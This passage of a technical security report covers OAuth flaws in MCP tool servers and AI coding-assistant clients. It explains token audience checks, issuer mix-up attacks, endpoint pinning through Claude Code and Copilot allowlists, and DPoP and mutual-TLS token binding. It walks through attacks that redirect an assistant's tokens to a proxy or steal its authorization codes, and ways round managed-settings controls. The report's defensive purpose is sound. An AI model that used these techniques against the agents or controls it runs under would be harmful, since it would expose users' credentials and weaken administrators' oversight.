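FastMCP, a framework for building MCP applications, had a flaw of this kind. According to Vulners' *CVE-2025-69196*, it mishandled the `resource` field and could issue tokens for a base address instead of the tool server the client requested. GCVE's *GHSA-5h2m-4q8j-pqpj* (2026) reproduces the March 2026 advisory, which recommends issuing each token for the exact server in the request. The receiving server can then reject a token that an attacker obtained through another server.

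A token's audience also has to be specific to one server. The MCP Registry is a catalogue of tool servers, and others can run their own copies of its software. The software checked the audience of incoming tokens, but every copy checked for the same fixed string. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44428*, a token obtained while using one registry therefore worked at any other registry with the same code, including for publishing entries. The maintainers fixed this in version 1.7.6.

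### Tool servers that accept another service's token

The official TypeScript SDK had no built-in audience check for tool servers until October 2026. Its maintainers published an advisory on 20 October for the resulting flaw, CVE-2026-111771, which affects versions 1.6.0 to 1.31.0 and server versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), a German report on the advisory, gives the flaw's severity as medium.

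Suppose login.example issues tokens for a company's issue tracker, its wiki and its room-booking system. An attacker who breaks into the booking system can read the tokens that agents send there. If the issue tracker's tool server relies on an affected SDK, it may accept the same tokens and give the attacker access to tickets, because the tokens are unexpired and signed by the right authorization server.

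Versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 of the SDK contain the missing audience check, but it is off by default. According to Model Context Protocol's *Require authorization*, to enable it, developers must pass the server's address to the SDK's token check as `expectedResource` and make their own token-verification function report the token's audience. The SDK then rejects, with a 401, any token that is for another server or has no reported audience.

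If a developer makes only the first change, every user will be locked out, because the SDK treats an unreported audience as a wrong one. That failure is easy to notice. If the developer only upgrades, the server works exactly as before and still accepts the booking system's tokens. Servers built on Express, a common web framework, also need a second package upgraded, because version 2.0.1 of the Express package does not pass the setting on.

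The fixed versions came out on 2 October, 18 days before the advisory. Releasebot's *MCP TypeScript SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the release notes, which list `expectedResource` as one of two new options, "both off unless you set them". An operator who read the notes that week had little reason to think an existing server was at risk.

Since June 2025, MCP has required tool servers to check a token's audience. Developers could always do this in their own verification function, and KIberblick recommends it for anyone who cannot upgrade yet. The flaw affects developers who assumed the SDK's token check included the audience.

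The check would not have stopped either redirection. In Mitiga's attack, the captured token is for the correct server. In the attack on the Python SDK, an authorization server that ignores the `resource` field may issue the attacker a token for tools.example that passes the check.

### Metadata that passes the issuer match

An authorization server lists its addresses in a file, and the client must check that the issuer named in that file matches the site it fetched the file from. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a file fetched from attacker.example that names honest.example as its issuer. The client must reject that file.

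The OpenID community, which maintains a sign-in standard built on OAuth, has the same rule. *Certification clarification request*, a question about its certification tests, traces the rule to a worry that an attacker could trick a developer into using a false file that contains the attacker's token endpoint. It also reports that the test was causing trouble in UK open banking, where banks often publish several such files at different addresses for one authorization server, and only one of those addresses can match the issuer.

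An attacker can pass the check by naming its own server as the issuer. Suppose notes.example directs the assistant to an authorization server at attacker.example, whose file lists attacker.example as the issuer. The file can still list login.example's sign-in page alongside the attacker's token endpoint, as in the attack on the Python SDK.

The rules allow this because the authorization endpoint and the token endpoint are separate entries in the metadata, and neither has to belong to the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Metadata* (Jones, 2018) describes the metadata as something a server may assert about itself over HTTPS. Matching the issuer confirms who published the file, but the publisher can list anyone's sign-in page. Before MCP existed, *Discovery / Security Considerations*, a proposal for the OpenID standard, warned of metadata that combines a legitimate provider's authorization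 endpoint with a malicious token endpoint.

Login.example must also recognise the assistant. If the assistant's identifier is a web address, as MCP now prefers, login.example can look it up. With automatic registration, the attacker's metadata can also list login.example's registration endpoint. The assistant then registers at login.example but stores the result under attacker.example. If login.example issues a client secret during registration, the assistant will later send that secret to the attacker, even though it keeps its credentials separate as the rules require.

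### The issuer returned with the code

In a mix-up attack, a client sends one authorization server a code that another issued. The July rules' countermeasure comes from *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*, by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett. The authorization server adds its issuer identifier, in a field called `iss`, to the response that returns the code through the browser.

The assistant must record the expected issuer before it opens the browser, in the same place as the PKCE verifier. In the example it records attacker.example, because that is the issuer in the metadata it accepted. The user signs in at login.example, which returns the code with login.example in the `iss` field. The issuers do not match, so the assistant must not send the code to any token endpoint, and the attacker gets neither the code nor the verifier.

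This works only if login.example sends the field, and Model Context Protocol recommends but does not require it. The client's duties depend on whether the authorization server's metadata promises an `iss` field and whether one arrives:

| Metadata promises `iss` | `iss` arrives | What the client must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Reject the response |
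| No | Yes | Compare it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continue |

The attacker controls the metadata in this attack and will not promise `iss` in it, because the assistant would then reject any response without the field. If login.example sends `iss` anyway, the assistant finds the mismatch, but if it doesn't, the assistant sends the code and the verifier to the attacker.

The rule for checking `iss` when an authorization server's metadata doesn't advertise it is therefore more important than the Model Context Protocol's justification suggests. The protocol presents the rule as a convenience for servers that begin sending the field before they update their metadata, but without it, an attacker could disable the comparison by not advertising `iss`.

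A future revision of the Model Context Protocol is expected to require authorization servers to send the `iss` field. Some products already send it. Janssen's *Authorization Server Issuer Identification (RFC 9207)* describes an authorization server that includes it by default, whether sign-in succeeds or fails. A company can check whether its own server does by looking for `iss` in the address the browser returns to after sign-in.

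The issuer comparison is exact, including capitalization and any trailing slash, so https://login.example and https://login.example/ count as different issuers. The same check applies when sign-in fails, and if the issuer is wrong, the client must not display the error message, since an attacker may have written it.

Checking the returned issuer does not protect against a redirected tool address. The proxy in Mitiga's attack can leave the authorization server's metadata unchanged. The assistant then records login.example as the expected issuer, the user signs in there, and login.example returns its own issuer. The two values match, and the assistant sends the new access token to the proxy.

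### Requests with no authorization response

The `iss` field arrives with the authorization code, so it protects only sign-ins that go through a browser. When the assistant refreshes a token, or an unattended job sends its client secret, the credential is sent before any response arrives, so checking the response would be too late.

These requests depend on the issuer match and on separate credentials. If an attacker takes over tools.example after the sign-in and lists attacker.example in its metadata, keeping the credentials separate prevents login.example's refresh token from reaching attacker.example.

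The attacker could instead publish metadata that names login.example as the issuer but lists the attacker's token endpoint. A client that skips the issuer match would look up its credentials for login.example and send them to the attacker. The match prevents this because the client rejects the metadata when it did not come from login.example. Storing credentials separately for each issuer therefore protects them only if the client also performs this match.

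Neither check helps if the mix-up succeeded at the first sign-in because login.example did not send `iss`. The assistant then stores any refresh token it receives under attacker.example, so later comparisons detect no mismatch.

An unattended job can keep its client secret separate only if the developer has recorded the issuer, for example through the Python SDK setting that The Hacker News described.

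A web redirect can also send a request away from the correct address. CVE-2026-111769, another of the TypeScript advisories of 20 October, covers a redirect flaw much like the one in the Python SDK. According to KIberblick, clients could resend refresh tokens and client secrets to other domains. All five checks could pass before the redirect, because it happens after the client has chosen where to send the request.

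Versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 fix this without any change to the developer's code. Anyone whose client may have followed such a redirect to a stranger's server should replace the keys and secrets that client was using.

### Flaws in 119 live servers

A May 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, led from Fudan University, shows how far deployed servers were from following even the older rules. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each one an MCP greeting, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. A manual review of 100 of these found one that was not a tool server.

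The researchers also sampled servers from the 40.55% that required no authentication. Most of the sample were tests or demonstrations, but one server let anybody search more than 5,000 of a company's internal customer records. The checks described above concern only the 30.45% of all servers that used OAuth.

To choose OAuth servers for the flaw tests, the researchers started with those that offered automatic registration, because registering by hand with each operator would have taken too long.

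| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Used OAuth | 2,428 |
| Advertised automatic registration | 1,118 |
| Removed as duplicates | 387 |
| Removed because they needed no authentication | 32 |
| Removed because the researchers could not test them | 573 |
| Removed because they completed sign-in without any user action | 7 |
| Tested | 119 |

The 573 untestable servers included 316 behind strict company access controls, 207 that failed during connection or use, and 50 that did not actually support registration. Operators with such strict controls may well be more careful about OAuth too, so the 119 servers are a poor basis for estimating how common the flaws are among all 2,428.

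Every one of the 119 had at least one flaw, and the researchers found 325 in total, or about 2.7 per server. They reported the flaws to the operators and obtained nine CVE numbers. Their nine flaw types fall into four groups:

| Group | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|
| Automatic registration | Accepting any return address for the code; accepting client identifiers that nobody registered |
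| Sign-in to a further service | Dropping PKCE on the second sign-in; leaving the code's onward route open to tampering |
| Clients on users' machines | Accepting missing or weak PKCE; not showing users where the code will go |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | Unchecked return addresses; a missing or predictable session value; codes that work twice |

Registration flaws affected 96.6% of the tested servers. In the most direct attack, an attacker registers a client with a return address the attacker controls, then persuades a user to approve it on the genuine sign-in page. The authorization server then sends the code to the attacker, who doesn't need to intercept traffic between the client and any server. The rate is high partly because the test included only servers that let strangers register clients, but the finding still gives MCP's maintainers a good reason to deprecate automatic registration.

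Flaws related to clients on users' machines affected 85.7%. The PKCE flaws in this group remove the protection against intercepted authorization codes that the 2026 rules rely on.

The study does not measure how often the attacks on Claude Code or the Python SDK would succeed. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the user's device, the tool server and the authorization server were not compromised, so the study excludes malicious code on a developer's laptop and hostile tool servers. None of their nine flaw types concerns refresh requests, token audiences or issuer checks. They tested servers, with VS Code Copilot as the only client, but the client is responsible for four of the five checks in the July rules.

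## Endpoint pinning

An MCP check compares two addresses. Endpoint pinning sets one of them in advance, so the client has a value that came from neither the tool server nor the network.

### Three kinds of pin

| What someone fixes in advance | What this stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The tool server's address, such as https://tools.example | Connections to a proxy or unknown server at another address | A takeover of tools.example, or interception on the way to it |
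| The issuer and its token endpoint, such as those of login.example | A tool server that directs codes, refresh tokens or client secrets elsewhere | Capture of access tokens in front of the tool server |
| The server's TLS certificate or key | An impostor at the right address with a certificate the client would otherwise accept | A takeover of the server, or theft of its private key |

An HTTPS client normally accepts a certificate for tools.example from any certificate authority it trusts. An attacker who can route the client's traffic through a proxy and add an authority to the client's trusted list can therefore impersonate tools.example at its correct address. An address pin does not detect this, but a pin on the server's public key does, because the proxy lacks the matching private key.

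Anthropic explains that when Claude Code downloads a company's settings, it ignores any proxy or certificate-authority values in its saved copy until the server confirms them. Otherwise, those values could redirect or intercept the confirmation request. This protects only the settings download and does not pin any tool server's certificate. A proxy set in the user's own shell or settings still applies.

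The Python SDK's issuer setting is a pin of the second kind. Claude Code has a similar option, `authServerMetadataUrl`, which makes it read the authorization server's metadata from a fixed HTTPS address instead of discovering it through the tool server. The token endpoint then comes from that metadata file, so the pin is as trustworthy as the server hosting the file. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also requests all the scopes listed in that file unless someone sets the scopes separately.

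### Where the pin is stored

In Mitiga's attack, malicious code running under the developer's account changed the tool server's address to that of a proxy. If the developer had kept a list of approved addresses in the same home folder, the code could have added the proxy to the list first.

By default, Claude Code's allowlist combines entries from every level of settings, including the user's own `~/.claude/settings.json`, so anything that can edit that file can approve another address. An administrator can prevent this with the `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` setting, which makes Claude Code ignore allowlists outside the company's managed settings.

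The managed settings can be in a system directory: `/Library/Application Support/ClaudeCode/` on macOS, `/etc/claude-code/` on Linux, or `C:\Program Files\ClaudeCode\` on Windows. Changing files there normally takes administrator privileges, which Mitiga's chain did not need.

Many developers, however, are administrators on their own laptops, so they can edit the managed file, and so can a malicious package that they install with administrator rights. Anthropic notes that device-management software can undo such edits by restoring the file on a schedule. Under Windows Subsystem for Linux, even ordinary users can write to `/etc/claude-code`. The managed file can also be a link to another file, in which case the policy is only as well protected as that file.

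A company can instead publish its settings from Anthropic's web console, and Claude Code downloads them at startup and every hour. Anthropic calls this "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On an unmanaged device, a user can bypass it without administrator rights. An edit to the local copy of the settings lasts until the next successful download. If a download fails, Claude Code continues with that copy by default. The setting `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` makes it exit instead, so an outage at Anthropic would also stop developers from starting Claude Code.

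### How Claude Code decides which servers to load

Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* describes several levels of control:

| Managed setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `managed-mcp.json` | Users get a fixed set of servers and cannot add others |
| `managedMcpServers` | Every user gets the listed remote servers and keeps their own |
| `allowedMcpServers` with `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` | Users add servers themselves, but only those that match the list load |
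| `deniedMcpServers` | Matching servers do not load, even if they are also on the allowlist |

An allowlist for the issue tracker and the company's internal tools might look like this:

```
{
  "allowManagedMcpServersOnly": true,
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://tools.example/*" },
    { "serverUrl": "https://*.internal.example/*" }
  ]
}
```

The asterisk stands for any text. An asterisk in the hostname also changes which ports match, a detail that Anthropic documents and an administrator could easily miss:

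| Address in the developer's settings | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| https://tools.example/mcp | Loads | The host matches, on the default port |
| https://tools.example:8443/mcp | Does not load | A full hostname with no port matches only the default port |
| https://wiki.internal.example:8443/mcp | Loads | A hostname with an asterisk matches every port |
| http://localhost:9000/mcp | Does not load | No entry covers a local address |

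An allowlist entry can also match a server by name, but Anthropic warns against relying on this for security. Users choose the names, so a server called "atlassian" can have any address. Once the list contains any URL entry, Claude Code ignores name entries for remote servers. Tool servers that run on the user's machine have to match an exact command, including every argument in order.

Before it loads a server, Claude Code combines the lists, checks the denylist and then checks the allowlist. Nothing overrides a match on the denylist. Users can always add to the denylist, so malicious code could switch off an approved server but could not use the denylist to approve a new one.

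A company may have managed settings in several places. Claude Code ranks those from Anthropic's servers first, then device-management policies, then files on the machine. By default it uses the highest-ranking source that contains any policy and ignores the others, with some exceptions for tool servers. Since version 2.1.273, any of these sources can turn on `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` or add to the denylist, but the allowlist comes from the highest-ranking source that has one. If the security team installs a strict allowlist on each laptop and another administrator publishes a looser one in the web console, the looser list replaces the strict one. If `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` is on but no source has an allowlist, every server not on the denylist loads.

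Supplying a server's definition pins the endpoint more strongly than adding its address to an allowlist. If an administrator supplies Atlassian's server through `managedMcpServers`, Claude Code uses that definition and ignores any with the same name in the user's settings. The administrator can also include the OAuth options, so one protected entry can fix the addresses of both the tool server and the authorization server's metadata. With an allowlist entry, Claude Code checks only the tool server's address, and the user's settings still determine the metadata address.

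This protection can lapse if the supplied definition comes from Anthropic's servers. Claude Code waits up to 30 seconds for confirmation of that definition and starts without it if none arrives. An altered entry with the same name might then take effect, so the company should also have an allowlist.

### What the lists do not cover

The Claude desktop app delivers some connectors to Claude Code from inside its own process, and none of the checks above apply to them. Administrators control these connectors through the organization's settings on claude.ai. For connectors that people add there, Anthropic says its own servers fetch the authorization server's metadata and exchange the code for tokens. A pin on the developer's laptop doesn't affect those requests.

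Sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud do not read files on the laptop, so their rules have to come from the web console. Claude Code's managed settings do not apply to other agents on the same machine.

A mistake in file permissions can be harder to notice than a syntax error. Claude Code refuses to start if the managed settings file contains invalid JSON, but it starts without the restrictions if only root can read the file and no other managed source supplies a policy. After any change, an administrator should run `/status` from an ordinary user's account to see which managed source is in use.

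### The same lists in GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, a competing coding assistant, has allowlists and denylists with the same setting names. GitHub released them for general use in August 2026. They apply in the Copilot app, its command-line tool and VS Code (GitHub, *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*, 2026).

| | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Can a user's settings extend the company's allowlist? | Yes, unless an administrator turns on the lock | No |
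| What if several company policies apply? | The highest-ranking allowlist counts | A server must pass every layer |
| Which source ranks highest? | The vendor's servers | Device management, in VS Code |

Copilot's defaults protect better against an edited server address. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains that VS Code checks a server's URL again after filling in variables, and that an edited entry must match the company's rules even if it keeps its old name. Copilot downloads the policy at each sign-in and refreshes it hourly, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026).

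Copilot also has an older restriction that depends on a private registry, a company's catalogue of approved servers. It compares only names or identifiers, and GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* warns that people can bypass it by editing configuration files. An administrator who chose "Registry only" would get very little protection against a redirected address. GitHub recommends the managed lists instead.

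The managed lists also have gaps. In Copilot's cloud sessions, they do not cover tool servers defined in a repository's custom agent profile. GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* suggests using a firewall to block the domains those servers need. VS Code can also run Claude and OpenAI's Codex, but neither enforces Copilot's rules, so VS Code disables both by default when a company has managed settings. If an administrator allows Claude there, the company also needs Anthropic's managed settings.

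### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

Many companies already use an identity provider, a service that signs employees in and decides which applications they may use. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension, lets the identity provider also decide which tool servers they may use. According to MCP.Directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)*, the extension became stable on 18 June 2026.

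The Agentic AI Foundation describes the exchange. For the issue tracker it would work as follows:

1. The employee signs in at the company's identity provider, and the assistant receives an identity token.
2. The assistant sends that token back to the identity provider and asks for permission to use tools.example.
3. If company policy allows it, the identity provider returns a signed grant called an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant).
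4. The assistant sends the grant to login.example, which returns an access token.
5. The assistant sends the access token to tools.example with each request.

The employee sees no separate consent page for the issue tracker. The accepted Model Context Protocol proposal is meant to spare employees from authorizing each service by hand and to let administrators see and control which tool servers people use. Access can follow an employee's role, so someone who moves from sales to finance loses one set of tools and gains another. When an employee leaves, the identity provider stops issuing grants, but access tokens already issued may work until they expire.

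This controls grants but does not pin addresses. Archestra, whose product acts as an MCP client, describes the result of step 4 as "a normal MCP access token". The assistant sends that token to whatever address it has stored for the tool server. If malicious code has replaced that address with a local proxy's, the proxy receives the token.

The identity provider can still block the attack. If the assistant requests a grant for the proxy's address, the identity provider should find no such server in its policy and refuse. But this check does not help if the assistant already has a token for tools.example or still requests one under the real name.

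The extension also does not replace an allowlist. Unless the client blocks unapproved servers, a user could add notes.example and sign in there the ordinary way, without involving the identity provider.

The extension also needs support from the identity provider, the client and the tool server's authorization server, which usually come from different companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) group that coordinates its adoption warns that it is useful only if all three work together. The OpenID Foundation (2026) included it in plans for an interoperability test of MCP clients and other companies' tool servers.

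### The cost of fixed addresses

When a service moves its tool server, every client with the old address pinned loses access until an administrator updates the pinned address. In Claude Code, a server that no longer matches disappears from the user's list without a warning. The developer may report a broken tool, and a busy administrator may approve whatever address is in the developer's settings, which in an attack like Mitiga's would be the proxy's address.

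An issuer pin likewise gives up a benefit of discovery, since the service can no longer switch authorization servers without telling its clients. Certificate pins need the most upkeep because they fail at every renewal unless the operator keeps the same key or distributes the new one in advance. Certificate pinning therefore suits internal servers better than outside services, since a company can arrange this for its own servers but cannot expect Atlassian to warn it about every new key.

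Developers who build tool servers have to test them at local addresses. Anthropic's examples include a pattern that allows every port on the local machine, `http://localhost:*/*`. An allowlist with that entry would permit Mitiga's proxy. An administrator can give the few developers who need local testing a separate policy instead of weakening everyone's.

Pinning also conflicts with an agent's ability to find new tools while it works. Someone has to approve each new server before the agent can connect, which may take days even if the task takes minutes. Broad patterns require fewer approvals, but a pattern like `https://*.internal.example/*` also admits a forgotten subdomain that an attacker has taken over. An approved server can still be unsafe. Anthropic, for example, reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not audit their security.

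### Pinning against the two redirections

An allowlist that only an administrator can change would probably have stopped the capture in Mitiga's attack. The hook would still have changed Atlassian's address, but the local proxy would not have been on the allowlist, so Claude Code would not have sent it the token. The developer would have lost access to Jira unless the company had supplied the Atlassian entry itself.

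The malicious code could still copy tokens from disk on Linux or try to intercept traffic to the correct address, but the attacker would have to give up the simplest method in Mitiga's chain or obtain administrator rights.

A company needs to pin both the tool server and the issuer to protect against the Python SDK flaw. Suppose the assistant has login.example pinned as the issuer for tools.example. If an attacker takes over tools.example and publishes a false token endpoint, the assistant ignores that endpoint. But the pin applies only to the entry for tools.example. If a user adds notes.example, the new entry has no pin, so the original attack still works. A list of approved tool servers prevents this by stopping the assistant from connecting to notes.example.

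The client also has to apply the pin to every request after the first. The Python SDK's redirect flaw could bypass an address pin. GitLab notes that the SDK also forwarded custom headers, including any API keys in them, to the new host.

### Gateways and stored tokens

Pinning would not have helped Drift's customers, because the attacker sent the stolen tokens to Salesforce's genuine address from other machines.

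Some companies put a gateway between their agents and outside tool servers. Each laptop then needs only one approved address, and the company can also pin the gateway's certificate because it runs the gateway. If the gateway also signs in to the outside services, the laptops never hold tokens for services like Jira or GitHub, so malicious code on a laptop cannot copy them. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy similarly authenticates to each connector with the permission the user granted in claude.ai.

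A gateway that holds tokens is a custodian like Drift, so a break-in there could expose every employee's accounts. If malicious code on a laptop can copy the credential that the laptop presents to the gateway, it could also use the gateway without obtaining the tokens.

Gateways also complicate the allowlist. The proxy in Claude Code's cloud sessions rewrites each connector's URL, so an entry for the original address no longer matches. In self-hosted sessions, the administrator has to approve the proxy's addresses instead. The allowlist then controls whether the agent reaches the right proxy, but the proxy's settings determine where it sends the tokens for Jira. A company that runs its own gateway therefore also has to pin the outside tool servers and issuers in the gateway's settings.

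## Token binding with DPoP and mutual TLS

Endpoint pinning controls where a client sends its tokens. If a token still reaches someone else, token binding makes it useless to them, because the server also requires proof that the sender holds a particular private key. Two IETF standards, DPoP and mutual TLS, add token binding to OAuth. With DPoP, the client signs a short statement for each request. With mutual TLS, it proves that it holds the key while setting up the encrypted connection.

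### How DPoP works

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) defines the method. The IETF published it as RFC 9449 in September 2023. The assistant first generates a key pair, then keeps the private key and signs with it. The public key lets others check those signatures but not produce new ones.

When the assistant asks login.example for a token, it attaches a DPoP proof, a short signed statement that includes the public key. Login.example checks the signature and calculates a fingerprint of the key:

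```
key fingerprint = BASE64URL(SHA-256(public key))
```

It puts the fingerprint in the access token and returns the token with the type "DPoP" instead of "Bearer". If the token is only a reference to a record at login.example, tools.example gets the fingerprint when it looks up the record.

The assistant then signs a new proof for every tool call and sends it with the access token. A proof for a call at 10:20 would contain these fields:

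| Field | Meaning | Content in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `htm` | The HTTP method | POST |
| `htu` | The address of the request, without any query string | https://tools.example/mcp |
| `iat` | The time of signing | 10:20:05, written as a Unix timestamp |
| `jti` | An identifier that no other proof shares | A random string |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token | BASE64URL(SHA-256(access token)) |
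| `nonce` | An unpredictable value from the server, if it uses one | The latest value from tools.example |

Tools.example checks the signature, compares the key's fingerprint with the one in the access token, and compares the other fields with the request. A thief who has copied only the token can generate a new key and sign a proof with it, but the new key's fingerprint will not match the one in the token.

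The time and identifier in a proof limit its reuse if it is captured. Fett and colleagues recommend that servers accept a proof for only seconds or minutes. A server can also record the identifiers it has seen and reject repeats, although this is difficult when several machines behind one address don't share their records.

A nonce lets the server control how long a DPoP proof remains usable. If a request lacks the current nonce, the server rejects it and includes the nonce in the error, and the client retries with a new proof containing that nonce. The server can also send the next nonce with a successful response to avoid this extra exchange later.

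### Which refresh tokens the standards bind

| Type of client | DPoP | Mutual TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Public, such as a desktop assistant | The authorization server must bind the refresh token to the key in the client's proof | The authorization server should bind the refresh token to the client's certificate |
| Confidential, such as a web application with a client secret | No binding to the DPoP key, because the client already authenticates at each refresh | Indirect binding, if the client authenticates with a certificate |

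A desktop assistant has to sign each refresh request with the same key it used to get the refresh token. A thief with only a copy of the refresh token can't use it, even if reuse detection fails because the user is on holiday.

DPoP protects a web application less if an attacker has both its refresh token and its client secret. The attacker can authenticate as the application, attach a proof signed with their own key, and receive an access token bound to that key. The Python SDK flaw exposed client secrets, so DPoP would not have protected the affected applications' refresh tokens.

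### A proof signed for the proxy's address

Suppose an attack like Mitiga's replaces https://tools.example/mcp in the assistant's settings with a local proxy's address, http://localhost:9000/mcp. The assistant signs its proofs for the localhost address, and the proxy forwards one to tools.example with the access token. The server at tools.example refuses the request because the address in the proof doesn't match its own.

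The proxy can't correct the address without invalidating the signature, and it can't sign a new proof without the assistant's private key. The developer sees an error instead of the tickets, so the attack is no longer silent.

For this to work, tools.example must have the correct value for its public address. Many web services sit behind a load balancer and work out their address from request headers, which a proxy can change. A tool server should instead compare the address in the proof with a fixed address in its configuration.

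Tools.example must also require a proof. Fett and colleagues say a server that supports only bearer tokens would probably accept a DPoP token without checking the key. Their standard also lets a client send a DPoP token as a bearer token when the server asks for one, and a hostile proxy could ask for one too. A server that supports both types must therefore reject a DPoP token that arrives as a bearer token. If tools.example skips that check, the proxy can use the captured token despite the fingerprint inside it.

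The address check also blocks legitimate proxies that change the destination. A company gateway could not forward the assistant's proofs, so it would need its own key and token for tools.example.

### Interception at the correct address

An attacker can intercept traffic without changing the address by using a proxy whose certificate the assistant accepts. The assistant then signs its DPoP proofs for https://tools.example/mcp, so tools.example accepts them when the attacker forwards them.

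The attacker can read the tickets in the replies because DPoP does not encrypt anything. A server nonce does not help either, since the attacker relays it to the assistant, which returns it in a valid proof.

The attacker may also be able to change the assistant's requests. Fett and colleagues state that the DPoP proof does not cover the request body or general headers. They left these out to keep DPoP simple and relied on HTTPS to protect everything else, but in this case the attacker has already decrypted the message.

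This gap matters particularly for MCP. In many web services, reading a ticket and deleting it use different methods or addresses, so a proof for one would not work for the other. An MCP client normally sends both as POST requests to the same address, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. An attacker could therefore replace a ticket search with an edit and keep the proof, provided the token's permissions allow edits. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the protocol now copies some message information into headers, but DPoP does not sign those headers either.

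If tools.example rejects repeated identifiers, each proof allows one request. A job with 200 tool calls gives the attacker at least 200 proofs to use or alter. The attacker could get more by returning errors, because the standard recommends that clients sign a new proof for each retry. If tools.example does not track identifiers, the attacker can send many requests with one proof until it expires.

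DPoP shortens an attacker's access after the interception ends. If tools.example accepts each proof for one minute, an attacker who intercepts an eight-hour job has access for at most eight hours and one minute. With one-hour bearer tokens, the maximum would be nine hours. Once the last proof expires, the attacker may still have an unexpired access token but has no valid proof to send with it.

WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) lists proxies that decrypt traffic among the ways bearer tokens leak, and describes DPoP as making token theft "a non-event". That description is reasonable for a thief who finds old tokens in a proxy's log, but too strong for an attacker who still controls the proxy.

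*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing each MCP message, including the tool's name and arguments. DPoP also allows extensions that add more of the request to the proof. Both the client and the tool server would have to support either approach.

### The first sign-in

Binding protects a token only if the authorization server binds it to the right key. An attacker who has obtained the authorization code and verifier, as in the attack on the Python SDK, can try to redeem them in three ways:

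| What the attacker sends to login.example | Result without further protection | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| The code and verifier, with no DPoP proof | A bearer token | A registration setting that makes DPoP compulsory for this client |
| The code and verifier, with a proof signed by the attacker's key | A token bound to the attacker's key | The client's key fingerprint in the authorization request |
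| The code and verifier, with the client's original proof | A refusal | The proof contains the attacker's address |

If a client's registration sets `dpop_bound_access_tokens` to true, login.example must reject any token request from that client without a DPoP proof. This prevents a downgrade to a bearer token, but the attacker can satisfy the requirement by signing a proof with their own key.

To prevent that, the client can put the fingerprint of its key in the `dpop_jkt` field when it opens the browser at login.example. Login.example stores the fingerprint and refuses to exchange the code for a token if the proof comes from a different key. In the Python SDK attack, the browser went directly to the genuine sign-in page, so the attacker could not have changed this field. If the field had been used consistently, the attacker should not have been able to redeem the stolen code.

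But the field is optional, and a client may decide whether to use DPoP by reading the authorization server's metadata. If the attacker supplies that metadata and leaves out DPoP support, the client may not send a fingerprint. A developer can avoid this by configuring the client to require DPoP regardless of the metadata.

An attacker could also send the browser through their own page and replace the fingerprint before the user reaches login.example. The client would then need to check the returned issuer to detect the mix-up.

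The same problem can arise when an attacker intercepts traffic to the real token endpoint. If the attacker replaces the assistant's proof during the first token request, login.example may bind the token to the attacker's key. The assistant's first tool call would then fail because its key doesn't match. But an attacker who also intercepts traffic to tools.example could re-sign each request and keep the integration working.

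The attacker could instead remove the proof and obtain a bearer token. A client that requires DPoP must discard a reply with any token type other than "DPoP", but an intermediary that can rewrite the reply can change the type to "DPoP". Login.example therefore has to require DPoP as well.

Unattended jobs that use a client secret have no browser step, so they cannot send `dpop_jkt`. If such a job sends its secret to a fake token endpoint, the attacker can present the secret at login.example with a new key, because DPoP proves possession of a key but does not authenticate the client.

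### Mutual TLS

In an ordinary HTTPS connection, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves during connection setup that it holds the matching private key. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley et al., 2020, RFC 8705) uses this to bind access tokens to the client's certificate.

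When the assistant requests a token over a mutual TLS connection, login.example puts a fingerprint of the assistant's certificate in the access token. When the assistant then calls a tool, tools.example compares that fingerprint with the certificate used on that connection. If they don't match, tools.example returns a 401.

Each copy of a desktop assistant can create its own certificate. The servers don't need to check who issued it, because the certificate is used only to prove that the copy holds the key.

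An attacker who wants to read the assistant's requests has to accept its encrypted connection in place of tools.example, then open a second connection to the real server. The attacker can't use the assistant's certificate on the second connection without the assistant's private key. The attacker also can't reuse the assistant's proof that it holds that key, because the proof is valid only for the first connection.

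Mutual TLS therefore stops both the local proxy and an intermediary at the correct address, as long as tools.example checks the certificate. An intermediary that only forwards the encrypted traffic can deliver the request but cannot read the token or change the tool's arguments.

Mutual TLS also lets unattended jobs authenticate without a client secret. A nightly job can authenticate to login.example with its certificate, so a false token endpoint receives no secret that the attacker could use at login.example.

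For a desktop assistant, mutual TLS gives less protection than DPoP at the first sign-in. RFC 8705 has no equivalent of `dpop_jkt` to tie the code to the assistant's certificate beforehand, so an attacker who has the code and verifier could redeem them over a connection using their own certificate.

The authorization server can also weaken the protection. If a client registered for certificate-bound tokens connects without a certificate, Campbell and colleagues let the server either return an error or issue an unbound token. The operator should choose the error, because an intermediary that terminates the TLS connection would otherwise receive a token it can use.

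### The cost of certificates

A server has to request the client's certificate while it sets up the connection, before it receives the access token and can check whether that token needs one. Operators therefore usually require certificates for everything on a server, or put the protected services on a separate hostname or port.

Authorization servers may list a second set of endpoint addresses in their metadata, called `mtls_endpoint_aliases`, and clients that use mutual TLS must prefer these to the ordinary ones. A company that pins or monitors token endpoints has to include the aliases, or it will be checking an address those clients don't use.

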